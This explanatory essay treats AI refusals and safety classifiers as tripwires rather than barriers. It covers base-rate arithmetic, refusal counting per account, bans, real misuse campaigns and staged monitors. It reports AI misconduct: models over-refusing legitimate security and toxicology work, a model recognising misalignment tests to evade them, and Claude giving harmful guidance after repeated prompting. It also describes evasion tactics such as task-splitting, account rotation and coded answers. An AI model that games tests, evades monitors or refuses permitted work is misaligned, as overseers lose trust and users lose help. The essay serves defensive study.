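# Trained safety behaviors as tripwires rather than barriers

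## What barriers and tripwires are, and how to judge an alarm

Companies that build AI models train them to refuse harmful requests, follow instructions and be honest about their own work, and much of the protection against misuse depends on these trained behaviors. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent from chemicals that anyone can buy, and the model refuses. The refusal is a barrier because it prevents the harm, or at least delays it. It can also be a tripwire, because it gives the company a reason to review that person's other conversations. A company that relies on refusals as barriers needs the model to refuse every rephrasing of the request, whereas a tripwire can work even if the model would have given in on the fifth try, as long as someone noticed the first.

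A *barrier* is a safeguard that prevents harm only if it holds at the moment of the attempt, like a locked door in an empty building. A *tripwire* is a signal that prompts a person or a system to investigate or intervene, but prevents nothing by itself. A safeguard is *load-bearing* if its failure alone would let the harm happen. A *trained disposition* is a tendency a model acquires through training, such as refusing harmful requests or following its instructions, unlike a restriction that engineers impose from outside, such as cutting off the model's network access. A refusal can be both a barrier and a tripwire. If nobody reads the logs, it is only a barrier, and if no other safeguard would stop the harm, that barrier is load-bearing.

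In AI policy, "tripwire" can also mean a threshold in an if-then commitment, which is a developer's promise to take certain precautions once a model can do some dangerous thing (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Such a threshold concerns a model's abilities, while a refusal that sets off an alarm concerns what a particular user has just tried.

### How models learn to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text of every kind, including recipes for poison. Its developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce sample answers, some of which are refusals. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person, or another model applying written principles, has marked one as better. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on safety strategy from Anthropic, which makes the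 Claude models, describes combining both methods with rewards for good outcomes. The same training teaches the model to follow instructions, because the samples and rewards favor answers that do what the instructions ask.

All of this shapes behavior on the training examples, but what the model does elsewhere depends on which features of those examples it has learned to respond to, and the developer cannot choose these directly. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traced needless refusals to harmless words that appear in harmful training requests. The model learns to react to those words, so it may refuse a programmer's request over a database command such as "drop" or "execute". Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended conduct they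 had trained on beforehand. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained refusals into three openly available models by three methods. No method simultaneously spread refusals over more than a few fragile components, preserved general ability and left the refusals easy to correct with small edits. The researchers warn against treating current methods as a reliable defense. The difficulty persists in the strongest models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote for the Anthropic team that studies Claude's inner workings that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

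A disposition this uneven makes a poor barrier. It may still make a useful alarm, because an alarm only needs to go off much more often for bad requests than for harmless ones. However, this alarm goes off only when the model refuses, so a bad request that gets past the model on the first try doesn't trigger it.

### Decoys, intruders and Bostrom's tripwires

Computer security has used alarms of this kind for decades. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, a programmer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, buried records of an invented "Strategic Defense Initiative Network" in his server. Intruders downloaded them, and somebody wrote Stoll a letter about the phony organization. Stoll and federal investigators traced the intruders to East German and Soviet intelligence (Thompson, 2003, *A New Way to Catch a Hacker*). A program called Tripwire, which appeared in 1992, checked the files on a Unix system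 for unauthorized changes, which helped administrators find what an intruder had altered or left behind.

In February 2003, the programmer Augusto Paes de Barros coined the term *honeytoken* for planted data, after the *honeypot*, a decoy with no legitimate use. Lance Spitzner, who ran a volunteer group that studied hackers with honeypots, gave the standard example in an article for Symantec (2003). A hospital has a great many patient records and hundreds of employees who may look at some of them, and it is hard to keep track of who may see which. So the hospital adds a record for a patient called John F. Kennedy. It has no such patient, so nobody has a legitimate reason to open the file, and an employee who does was very probably looking where they should not. The fake record does not protect the real ones, and Spitzner said that honeytokens are not designed to prevent attacks. He added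 that the person who triggers one may turn out to be a confused employee, so someone has to follow up by other means.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, describes his tripwires as tests that people run on a system without its knowledge, shutting it down if it crosses some boundary. Honeypots might also tempt a bad system into revealing itself. A summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies distinguishes tripwires by what they monitor. Behavioral tripwires detect attempts to break out of confinement, such as by radio communication. Ability tripwires are regular tests for new or fast-growing skills, and content tripwires monitor the system's internal processing, for example for a change in how it represents its final goals. Bostrom thought tripwires were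 useful during development and in combination with other methods, but he worried that an advanced AI might subvert them in an unforeseen way, and that developers whose work kept being interrupted might lose patience and undermine them.

Bostrom's scheme combines the signal and the shutdown. It helps to consider them separately, since the detector may work perfectly while the shutdown fails or nobody wants to carry it out. *Putting up Bumpers* treats them separately. It asks developers to assume that fine-tuning may produce a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, and to put much of their effort into detecting this. When an audit turns up a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the fine-tuning and tries again. Anthropic does not consider any single detection method robust enough to rely on. It expects half a dozen good ones to be very hard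 to evade together, at least for models that are not far beyond human experts, and the essay acknowledges that this is a bet.

For sufficiently general systems, no amount of work can produce a perfect barrier. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. The proof uses a program that first runs an arbitrary computation and then does something harmful. This program does harm exactly when the computation finishes, so a perfect harm detector could also determine whether any given computation ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do that. The theorem rules out perfect alarms as well as perfect barriers, but it covers all possible programs and has little bearing on any particular model. In practice, barriers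 and alarms have to be judged by their error rates.

### Why most alarms are false

*Recall* is the share of truly bad cases that a detector flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The *base rate* is how common bad cases are before anyone applies a detector. Whoever has to answer the alarm mostly wants to know its *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are truly bad, and this follows from the other quantities:

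precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

People tend to leave out the base rate when they estimate precision in their heads. Axelsson illustrates this mistake with a medical test in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick people who test positive.

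Axelsson then applied the point to a small computer installation with a few dozen users. It produces a million log records a day, which Axelsson groups into 100,000 events, and has perhaps two intrusions a day, each affecting one event. Suppose the detector catches every intrusion. If it also flags one in 100,000 harmless events, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it flags one in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms are real. At that point, Axelsson writes, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Missing some intrusions affects the share of real alarms much less. With the lower false alarm rate, a detector that catches only 70% of intrusions would still be right in about 58% of its alarms.

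The same calculation applies to refusals. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and it refuses 90% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the rest. It then refuses 90 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 1.8% of its refusals are true alarms. Training the model to refuse every harmful request would raise that share only to about 2%. To make half the refusals true alarms while still refusing 90% of harmful requests, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 0.5% to about 0.009%.

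The 10 harmful requests that got answers are the main worry if refusals are meant as a barrier. If refusals are used as an alarm, the worry shifts to the 5,000 innocent people now under suspicion, who are probably mostly students, novelists and programmers. Banning everyone whose request the model refused would be plainly wrong, since it would punish about 55 people with harmless requests for every person with a harmful one.

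A refusal is still useful evidence, and collecting it takes no extra work. It raises the chance that a given request is harmful from one in 10,000 to about one in 57. At that rate, finding one truly harmful request takes about 57 investigations on average, so investigating refusals is worthwhile if finding that request is worth more than the effort of 57 investigations. That is surely true of a request about a nerve agent, but probably not of a request for pirated song lyrics.

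Alarms are also easier to check now. Axelsson assumed one security officer with other duties, whereas a developer can have a second model read all 5,090 refused conversations. If the second model had the same error rates as the first, it would flag 81 of the harmful requests and 25 of the harmless ones, raising precision to about 76%. This assumes that the two models make mistakes independently, which is optimistic because models with similar training tend to make mistakes on the same cases. A developer can also wait for more evidence, since several refusals on one account are stronger evidence than a single refusal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyzed "waiting-time" policies for responding to signals, because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

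An alarm's usefulness also depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this with security officers, so he drew on research on power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. Attackers can exploit this. Axelsson cites advice going back to 1948 that a burglar should tackle an electronic alarm while the building is in normal use, when the guards are used to false alarms. Thompson likewise reported that many administrators ignored intrusion detectors much as people ignore car alarms, and found honeytokens appealing because they rarely go off by accident. A decoy that only half of the 100 harmful requesters touched, and that one harmless request in a million touched by mistake, would produce 50 true alarms and one false one. It would be a poor barrier because it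 would miss half the harmful requesters, but its alarms would be far easier to act on than the refusals.

### What an alarm does to repeated attempts

The calculations so far treat each request separately, but attackers try again. When a model refuses and nobody is watching, the attacker loses a few seconds and can rephrase the question. Suppose each attempt has a probability *s* of succeeding unseen, with *s* equal to 1%. The attacker then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. With enough attempts success is almost certain, and a stronger barrier only increases the number needed.

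Now say that each attempt also gets the attacker caught with probability *c*, and that being caught puts an end to the attempts. Any one attempt succeeds, or leads to capture, or does neither, in which case the attacker is back at the start. If *p* is the chance of succeeding before capture, then

p = s + (1 − s − c) × p, which gives p = s / (s + c).

If *s* is 1% and *c* is zero, *p* is 1, because an unwatched attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds. If *c* is 20%, *p* falls to 1/21, or about 5%, and the attack lasts fewer than five attempts on average. To hold an attacker with 300 tries to the same 5%, a barrier alone would have to cut *s* from 1% to less than 0.02%, nearly a sixtyfold improvement, and an attacker with 3,000 tries would still have about a 40% chance of success. Catching one attempt in five seems much more achievable.

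The formula can make alarms look more effective than they are in a few ways. Most obviously, *c* is the chance that someone catches the attacker and acts, which can be far lower than the chance that a detector goes off. In the earlier example, the model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and we can assume that it answers the other 10% without anyone noticing. If the staff investigate every refusal and stop every attacker they find, the attacker's chance of success is 10%. If they have time to investigate only one refusal in five, *c* falls to 18% and the chance of success rises to 36%. If false alarms have made them less diligent and they investigate only one in 50, the chance of success is 85%, and the tripwire makes little difference. A low base rate of attacks can therefore reduce *c*, because it lowers the alarm's precision, and false alarms take up the time and attention staff need to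 investigate real ones.

Even full attention to the alarms could not push the figure below 10%, because the model answers one harmful request in ten on the first try. An alarm that depends on a refusal cannot catch those requests. Making the model harder to fool therefore still helps, as does adding a second detector that does not depend on the model's own judgment.

Being caught also has to have lasting consequences. An attacker who can open a new account after each ban can keep trying, and a 1 in 21 chance of success on each account gives about a 62% chance of at least one success over twenty accounts. The same goes for twenty separate people who share whatever works. The value of the tripwire therefore depends partly on practical matters such as how hard it is to get another account.

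### What a tripwire needs, and how it stops working

These calculations assume three things that don't depend on the quality of the detector: a person or system with the power to act is watching, the response is faster than the harm, and the harm is of a kind that a response can still stop. A review that takes a day is too slow to recall an answer already on the screen, but it may be quick enough to prevent harm if the person still needs weeks to buy equipment and learn to use it. It is too slow for an AI agent that can delete a company's database in a few seconds. In that case, the alarm would have to pause the agent automatically, or a stronger safeguard would have to block the deletion. Even an automatic pause might not work on very capable systems. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* starts from the common concern that an advanced AI will prevent people from turning it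 off, because being off would interfere with its goals.

When somebody downloads a publicly released model and runs it on a private computer, only the person who made the request sees its refusals. *c* is then zero, whatever the detector's recall, and the refusal can only work as a barrier.

A tripwire that meets all these conditions when installed may later lose its signal without anyone noticing, because an alarm that has stopped working looks much like one that has had no attacks to detect. *Adaptation* occurs when attackers change their behavior to avoid the alarm. According to Thompson, thieves can defeat a scanner for planted credit card numbers by compressing and password-protecting the files they steal. *Training pressure* occurs when training rewards a model, on purpose or by accident, for not setting off the alarm. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) found that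 training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of misbehavior improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. *Recognition* occurs when a model infers from context that someone is watching or testing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment because, according to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, it had realized that they were tests.

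## Refusals as evidence about an account

A single refusal is weak evidence about the person who prompted it, but the company that runs the model and sells access to it (the provider) already has the records to count the refusals on each account.

Software marks each response as a refusal or not and records the account, time and subject. It counts refusals over some period for each account, and for groups of accounts that seem to belong to one person because they share, for example, a payment card or network address. Once the total reaches a threshold, a person or a second model reads the conversations and decides what to do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical company that temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns and finally bans a user who keeps making them. A human at the company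 reviews the worst cases and reports them to the authorities. Businesses that build products on another company's model can also monitor refusals, and *Enhancing AI Security with HiddenLayer's Refusal Detection* (Pearcy, 2025) advertises software that alerts their security staff.

### Three refusals in 20 requests

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and each makes 20 requests in the period under review. One account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser, someone who wants harmful help, so there are 100 of them. The model refuses half of the misusers' requests and 0.5% of everyone else's. If refusals are independent of one another, an account with refusal rate *q* reaches three or more with probability

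P = 1 − (1 − q)^20 − 20q(1 − q)^19 − 190q²(1 − q)^18.

The probability of at least three refusals is 99.98% for a misuser and about 0.013%, or one in 7,500, for an ordinary user. A threshold of three therefore flags nearly all of the 100 misusers and about 134 ordinary users, for a precision of about 43%. Investigating every refusal in the same population would give a precision of only 1%. The improvement is large because an ordinary user is flagged only after three mistaken refusals.

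The weak point is the assumption that refusals are independent. A toxicologist regularly asks about poisons, and whatever made the model refuse one question will probably make it refuse the next. The same is true of a programmer whose work is full of the harmless trigger words described earlier. Suppose 1,000 of the million accounts belong to toxicologists and the model refuses 10% of their requests. The table shows the results at three thresholds.

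| Refusals needed for a flag | Misusers flagged (of 100) | Ordinary users flagged (of about 999,000) | Toxicologists flagged (of 1,000) | Precision without toxicologists | Precision with toxicologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | about 4,470 | 608 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 100 | 134 | 323 | 43% | 18% |
| 4 | 100 | 3 | 133 | 97% | 42% |

If one account in a thousand belongs to a toxicologist, precision falls from 43% to 18%. Raising the threshold to four refusals removes nearly all the ordinary users flagged by chance but leaves 133 toxicologists, who now outnumber the misusers. Counting refusals can't do much more to separate these two groups, so someone has to read the conversations and perhaps ask users for proof of where they work.

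The period over which refusals are counted also matters. An ordinary user who makes 600 requests has about a 58% chance of getting at least three refusals, so a rule that counted them over an account's whole life would eventually flag most heavy users. Measuring the share of requests refused would reduce this problem, but a misuser could lower that share by adding harmless requests.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested a way around this on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. The monitor kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and gave them to a language model to judge together. Its score was the probability that it ranks a harmful case above a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. The openly available model Llama-3-70B scored 0.71 when it judged requests one at a time and 0.86 when it judged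 each user's saved requests together. A smaller model trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Dilution still reduced precision, and the method depends on the provider being able to trace all of a person's requests to that person. Unlike counting refusals, it can also pick up suspicious requests that the model answered.

Public figures on how often such systems punish the wrong people are hard to find. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it selected them from a larger number of bans because it had enough detail about the attackers' techniques, so the sample can't be used to estimate an error rate. The share of bans that a company reverses on appeal would be more informative. Anthropic publishes reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act that cover enforcement and complaint handling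 for some features of Claude.ai. Even a low reversal rate could understate wrongful bans, since some people who lose an account unfairly will open another one instead of appealing.

### Bans that do not last

Misusers can open another account too. If each attempt has a 1% chance of undetected success (*s*) and a 20% chance of capture (*c*), the earlier formula gives an attacker a 1 in 21 chance of success per account. The chance of at least one success over *n* accounts is 1 − (20/21)^n, which is about 50% at 14 accounts.

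Fourteen accounts is not many. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news, which at these made-up rates would give about a 76% chance of success. Operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A French-speaking hacktivist needed no accounts and ran a campaign against European political parties on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model. The hacktivist's traffic was mixed with that of the keys' owners. In such a case, the refusals count against the key's owner, and a ban would cut off the owner's business.

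### Managing misuse without a robust model

In the 2024 Redwood Research essay *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argued that detection and bans could prevent catastrophic misuse even if skilled users could always *jailbreak* the model, or get around its training. They assumed models no harder to fool than GPT-4 and Claude 2, the leading models of 2023. To prevent bioterrorism, they proposed removing biological data from the main model and offering a separate biology model only to people who had shown a passport or similar document. Several monitoring models would score each query, and experts would read the most suspicious ones. Evidence of bioterrorism would lead to a permanent ban and a referral to the FBI, and even an attempted jailbreak would lead to a ban.

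An amateur who wants to build a biological weapon probably needs hundreds of answers, while the provider needs to catch only one query. Suppose the experts can read 0.1% of all queries, and that this gives them a 5% chance of catching each harmful query from a competent attacker. Over 100 harmful queries, the chance of catching the attacker at least once is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

This figure is sensitive to its assumptions. If an attacker needs only 30 answers, the chance of catching them falls to 79%, and if 10 are enough, it falls to 40%. The essay acknowledges that a few very good answers might be dangerous, but considers this less likely. The calculation also treats queries as independent, whereas an attacker who gets past the monitors once may be able to do it again in the same way. If one attacker in ten has a method that the monitors never catch, the chance of catching an attacker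 is about 89%. Redwood Research named consistent evasion as the way the plan would fail, and hoped that bans would stop people before they found such a method. The number of attackers also matters, since with 200 there is about a 70% chance that at least one gets through. In response, the essay says that the company should either close the service or strengthen it substantially if more than three FBI investigations are open.

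The proposal for cybercrime was weaker from the start. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expected that companies might not be able to require identity documents for their main product, and they conceded that bans might then be ineffective. They relied instead on limiting the number of harmful queries. They thought AI would mostly make hacking cheaper, so keeping the damage under $100 million might only require keeping harmful queries under about 100,000. That was reasonable for a model that gives advice, but it fits less well now that models carry out intrusions themselves. In one case Anthropic describes, criminals using AI went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A human reviewer working through a queue of suspicious queries would probably not have reached theirs in time.

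Experience with biology so far supports the part of the plan that deals with identity. Anthropic now considers trusted-user programs the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a filter can't reliably identify a user's intent from highly technical questions.

### Counting a ban as a delay

In the formula s / (s + c), capture ends the attack, whereas Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, treat a ban as time lost to the attacker. Their paper sets out a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper considers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help.

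The hypothetical company hires a *red team*, people whose job is to get past the safeguards, and measures how long they take to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The company tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their measured time, because real bans would waste their time and make the results erratic. A separate team determines the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the team cannot try.

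These times go into a model of risk. Let *Q* be the number of requests a misuser would make per day without safeguards, and *E(r)* the total time lost to safeguards by the *r*-th request. The model assumes that

chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q days without them.

Suppose a misuser needs 100 answers and would ask for five a day, which takes 20 days. If each of four bans adds a five-day delay, the same progress takes 40 days. The last answer is still just as useful, so the bans reduce risk only if some people who would have kept going for 20 days are unwilling to keep going for 40. The company therefore also needs experts to estimate how long misusers will persist, which is surely among the hardest numbers in the model to get right. In this model, the assistant affects risk only through the time a misuser needs, so the effect of an arrest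 is not counted separately.

The company keeps testing after release and allows itself one month to respond when risk rises toward the limit. In a simulation with example values, risk crossed the limit three months after somebody released a universal jailbreak, so a month was fast enough. Clymer and colleagues call the parameters highly uncertain. They say the argument is hard to make when a few requests can do serious harm, and they leave harms that happen too quickly for such a response as an open problem. The 99.4% figure fails to hold under the same conditions, because both arguments depend on the attacker being slow.

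### What real campaigns show

Anthropic describes a case in which a block also worked as a tripwire. In May 2026 a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests for harm, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Although the classifier had blocked all the related exchanges, staff still investigated, partly because the work was due to take place at a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic does not allege that the scientists intended harm.

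The response was less successful than the detection. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden the traffic, and told governments and other AI companies. The operator was back within days, so in the terms of the safety case, the bans had delayed it by a few days. The platform also used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so those requests left no refusals in the log.

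In most of the other cases, refusals have no stated role in the discovery. Anthropic describes nine influence operations, campaigns to manipulate public opinion by deception. Outside tips led to two of them, one from a group that investigates Russian mercenaries and one from OpenAI, which had noticed a banned user's return. Anthropic credits its own detection systems and investigations for the other seven and does not say that any of those discoveries began with a refusal, though it may not want to explain its methods. These are also the most notable cases it found, so they are a poor guide to what it missed.

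Several actors carried on after a refusal. One, working on an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, negotiated milder wording. Another, in the Central African Republic, chose a different framing after Claude would not name real people as militants. In an operation linked to Chinese security services, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it gave guidance that named ten private citizens for police "control". That refusal failed as a barrier, but it left a record before the harmful answer, and someone who saw it quickly enough could have stepped in.

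Other campaigns produced far fewer refusals. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian actor who was building surveillance tools, but the safeguards were less consistent when the actor split the work into smaller pieces. In the example with 20 requests, a misuser whose refusal rate drops from 50% to 5% has less than an 8% chance of reaching three refusals. A Chinese company ran more than 4,700 fake dating profiles on Claude with instructions that looked like ordinary role play, and Claude almost always stayed in character in the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. A Russian buyer evading trade controls made mundane requests for price quotes and tender documents. Brown and colleagues draw a similar example from an OpenAI threat report, in which fraudsters used models at each step of applying for jobs. A request for a cover letter looks harmless on its own, and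 the fraud becomes visible only across many requests.

In cases like these, the useful evidence is the pattern of use. Anthropic looks at technical data and irregular activity to find accounts that belong to resale networks. It tries to trace them to an organization before acting, so that it can ban them together. This helps with the problem of the 14 accounts, because it leaves the attacker with fewer spare accounts. Anthropic can also require suspicious users to verify their identity.

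### Visible refusals and silent flags

A visible refusal also gives the user feedback. Some AI companies covertly collect a rival model's answers to train their own models, and one of them sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract its hidden reasoning. Anthropic's safeguards rejected the vast majority. The company then ran a larger campaign using the methods that had worked. In the formula, each visible refusal may raise *s* on the next attempt, because the attacker now knows what to avoid.

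A silent flag avoids this, because the user gets an answer while the provider records the request for review. If the provider later bans the account, it can wait long enough that the user can't tell which request was responsible. Redwood Research made the related point that rejecting moderately suspicious queries lets users experiment until something works, although the provider can look for this experimenting and ban people for it. More than 12,000 attempts, most of them rejected, should be extremely easy to notice, provided that someone can connect the accounts they come from.

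A silent flag still gives the user the answer, which no provider would accept if the request were for instructions to make a nerve agent. As a compromise, the provider can pass the request to a weaker model that cannot help much, as the Redwood essay also suggests, but honest users then get worse answers without knowing why. They also can't object to a suspicion they don't know about, whereas the toxicologist who sees a refusal can at least explain the request or complain. Silent flags make most sense when harm requires many answers and the provider can act before the last of them. When a single answer is dangerous, the model has to refuse, even though the attacker learns something from the refusal.

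### Partial answers and stricter treatment

Refusals also become less informative when models refuse less. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., August 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. For example, o3 gave detailed instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the question sounded technical, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious. The new training teaches three responses: a full answer, a "safe completion" that stays general and omits the dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Each response is scored from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and the two scores are multiplied, so an unsafe answer scores 0 however helpful it is.

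This was an improvement as a barrier. GPT-5's reasoning version was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on requests with unclear intent and 10 points safer on malicious ones. In a test on biological risks, 15% of its unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 43% of o3's. But a log that records only refusals now misses the requests that got a partial answer.

Replacing refusals with partial answers weakens the alarm, even though false alarms fall too. Suppose that partial answers replace four fifths of all refusals, so that the model refuses 10% of misusers' requests and 0.1% of everyone else's. Leaving out the toxicologists, a threshold of three then flags only 32 of the 100 misusers, along with about one ordinary user. Lowering the threshold to two catches 61 misusers but also flags 188 ordinary users, for a precision of about 24%. Before the change, a threshold of three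 caught practically all the misusers with a precision of 43%. The provider could recover some of the signal by recording partial answers separately, but they should count for less than refusals because a great many will go to curious or careful people.

OpenAI has since made refusals depend on the account, as *Path to Astra* (2026) describes for Astra, the company's first model to reach its "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Astra refuses a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, and the monitoring systems use more context for those users. An alarm about an account therefore makes the barrier stricter, which is a milder response than a ban and does less damage when the alarm is false.

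Treating refusals as evidence against an account could also create a feedback loop. OpenAI does not say what goes into an account's risk rating, but if refusals do, then a few of them raise the rating, and the higher rating leads to more refusals, which seem to confirm the suspicion. A security researcher who happens to get several refusals in the first week could find it hard to escape this loop. The remedy is to count a refusal as evidence only if the model would also have refused the same request from an ordinary account.

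Training a model to refuse more jailbreak attempts helps far more when someone acts on the refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and nobody responded to refusals, Astra's higher refusal rate would raise the average number of tries before a success from about 2.4 to about 12, which is a small obstacle for a patient attacker. If every refusal led to a lasting ban, the higher rate would cut the attacker's chance of ever succeeding from 41% to 8.5%.

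### Defenders who look like attackers

Stronger refusals can block legitimate security work, as happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and its staff needed to analyze the attack. According to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026), leading commercial models refused to process the evidence, which consisted of attack commands and malicious code. The models could not distinguish someone examining an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

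The investigators were in the toxicologist's position, and they were also in a hurry. If the providers had answered the requests and flagged them for review, the mistake would have taken some of a reviewer's time. But a real attacker who submitted the same material would have got the same help. Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, complained that no leading provider offered a verified way for legitimate investigators to get past the refusals. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access program after the incident. For Astra, it plans to open advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first and to more defenders later. It expects the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work in the meantime.

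## Safety classifiers that trigger a closer look

A safety classifier scores requests, answers or actions whether or not the main model refuses, so it might catch harmful requests that don't set off a refusal alarm. If the provider uses it as a barrier that blocks everything above a certain score, every false positive blocks an innocent user, so the provider has to set the threshold high and accept more misses.

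Staged monitoring eases this problem. A cheap detector scores every exchange (a request and its answer) and sends those it flags to a more careful, more expensive reviewer. A false positive now leads only to a second look, so the threshold can be much lower. Suppose the detector costs 1 unit per exchange and the reviewer costs 100. If the detector flags 5% of exchanges, the average cost is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per exchange, compared with 100 for carefully reviewing everything.

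The weakness is that the reviewer never sees what the lightweight detector misses. If the detector catches 90% of harmful exchanges and the reviewer recognizes 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Even a perfect reviewer would only raise that to 90%.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic built a staged system against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's previous system checked the request and the answer separately. Attackers got past it by scattering a harmful request across innocent-looking text, or by having the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the question. Anthropic replaced it with a classifier that reads the question and answer together. Testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often, but the new classifier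 cost 50% more to run.

To reduce computation, the team added an *activation probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input instead of its text. The model already computes this activity as it writes, so the probe only has to take a weighted sum of it. According to the paper, this takes about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word) for one openly available model, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

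In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe serves as a tripwire. It scores every exchange as the model writes and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's, and uses the combined score as a barrier, refusing if it is too high.

Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic. It marked 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with 0.38% for the first published version. The 0.05% includes any justified refusals, so the rate of false refusals can't be higher. A probe that blocked everything it flagged would have refused one query in 18, but only about one in 110 of the escalated queries was marked for refusal. The system used about a fortieth as much compute as the classifier that read every exchange.

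The evidence that the newer version is harder to fool than the earlier one, which used two language models in sequence, is weaker. In about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours, testers found one attack that got harmful detail on more than five of eight test questions, and none that worked on all eight. The earlier version let through about 0.0088 such attacks per thousand attempts. At that rate, the testers would have found about 1.7, so finding only one could easily be luck.

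### OpenAI's monitors and the meaning of a flag

OpenAI uses a similar design to monitor its own models during training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that run on every token a model produces and pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each more sophisticated and using more compute than the last. The investigators examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. A classifier may react when an agent opens a password file, but judging whether the agent had permission usually requires looking at the surrounding events.

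OpenAI's earlier monitoring focused on the uses it considered riskiest. The new system is mandatory for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which models at Sol's level or above use tools. Since August 7, 2026, it has also been mandatory whenever Astra uses tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring overhead is roughly 20% of the compute being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads.

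Anthropic's overhead appears to be far lower. Its first published classifiers added about 23% to compute, and the new system adds 3.5% as much compute as Anthropic's later version of that design, which suggests an overhead of around 1%. The difference is probably because Anthropic's system looks for one family of dangerous subjects in conversations, while OpenAI's investigators have to reconstruct what an agent did over a long task.

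OpenAI also monitors agents that its customers build. Its guide for those developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, says the monitor checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when, for example, it transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. A flag means that someone should review the agent's actions, but it doesn't establish that the user broke a rule or that the agent disobeyed.

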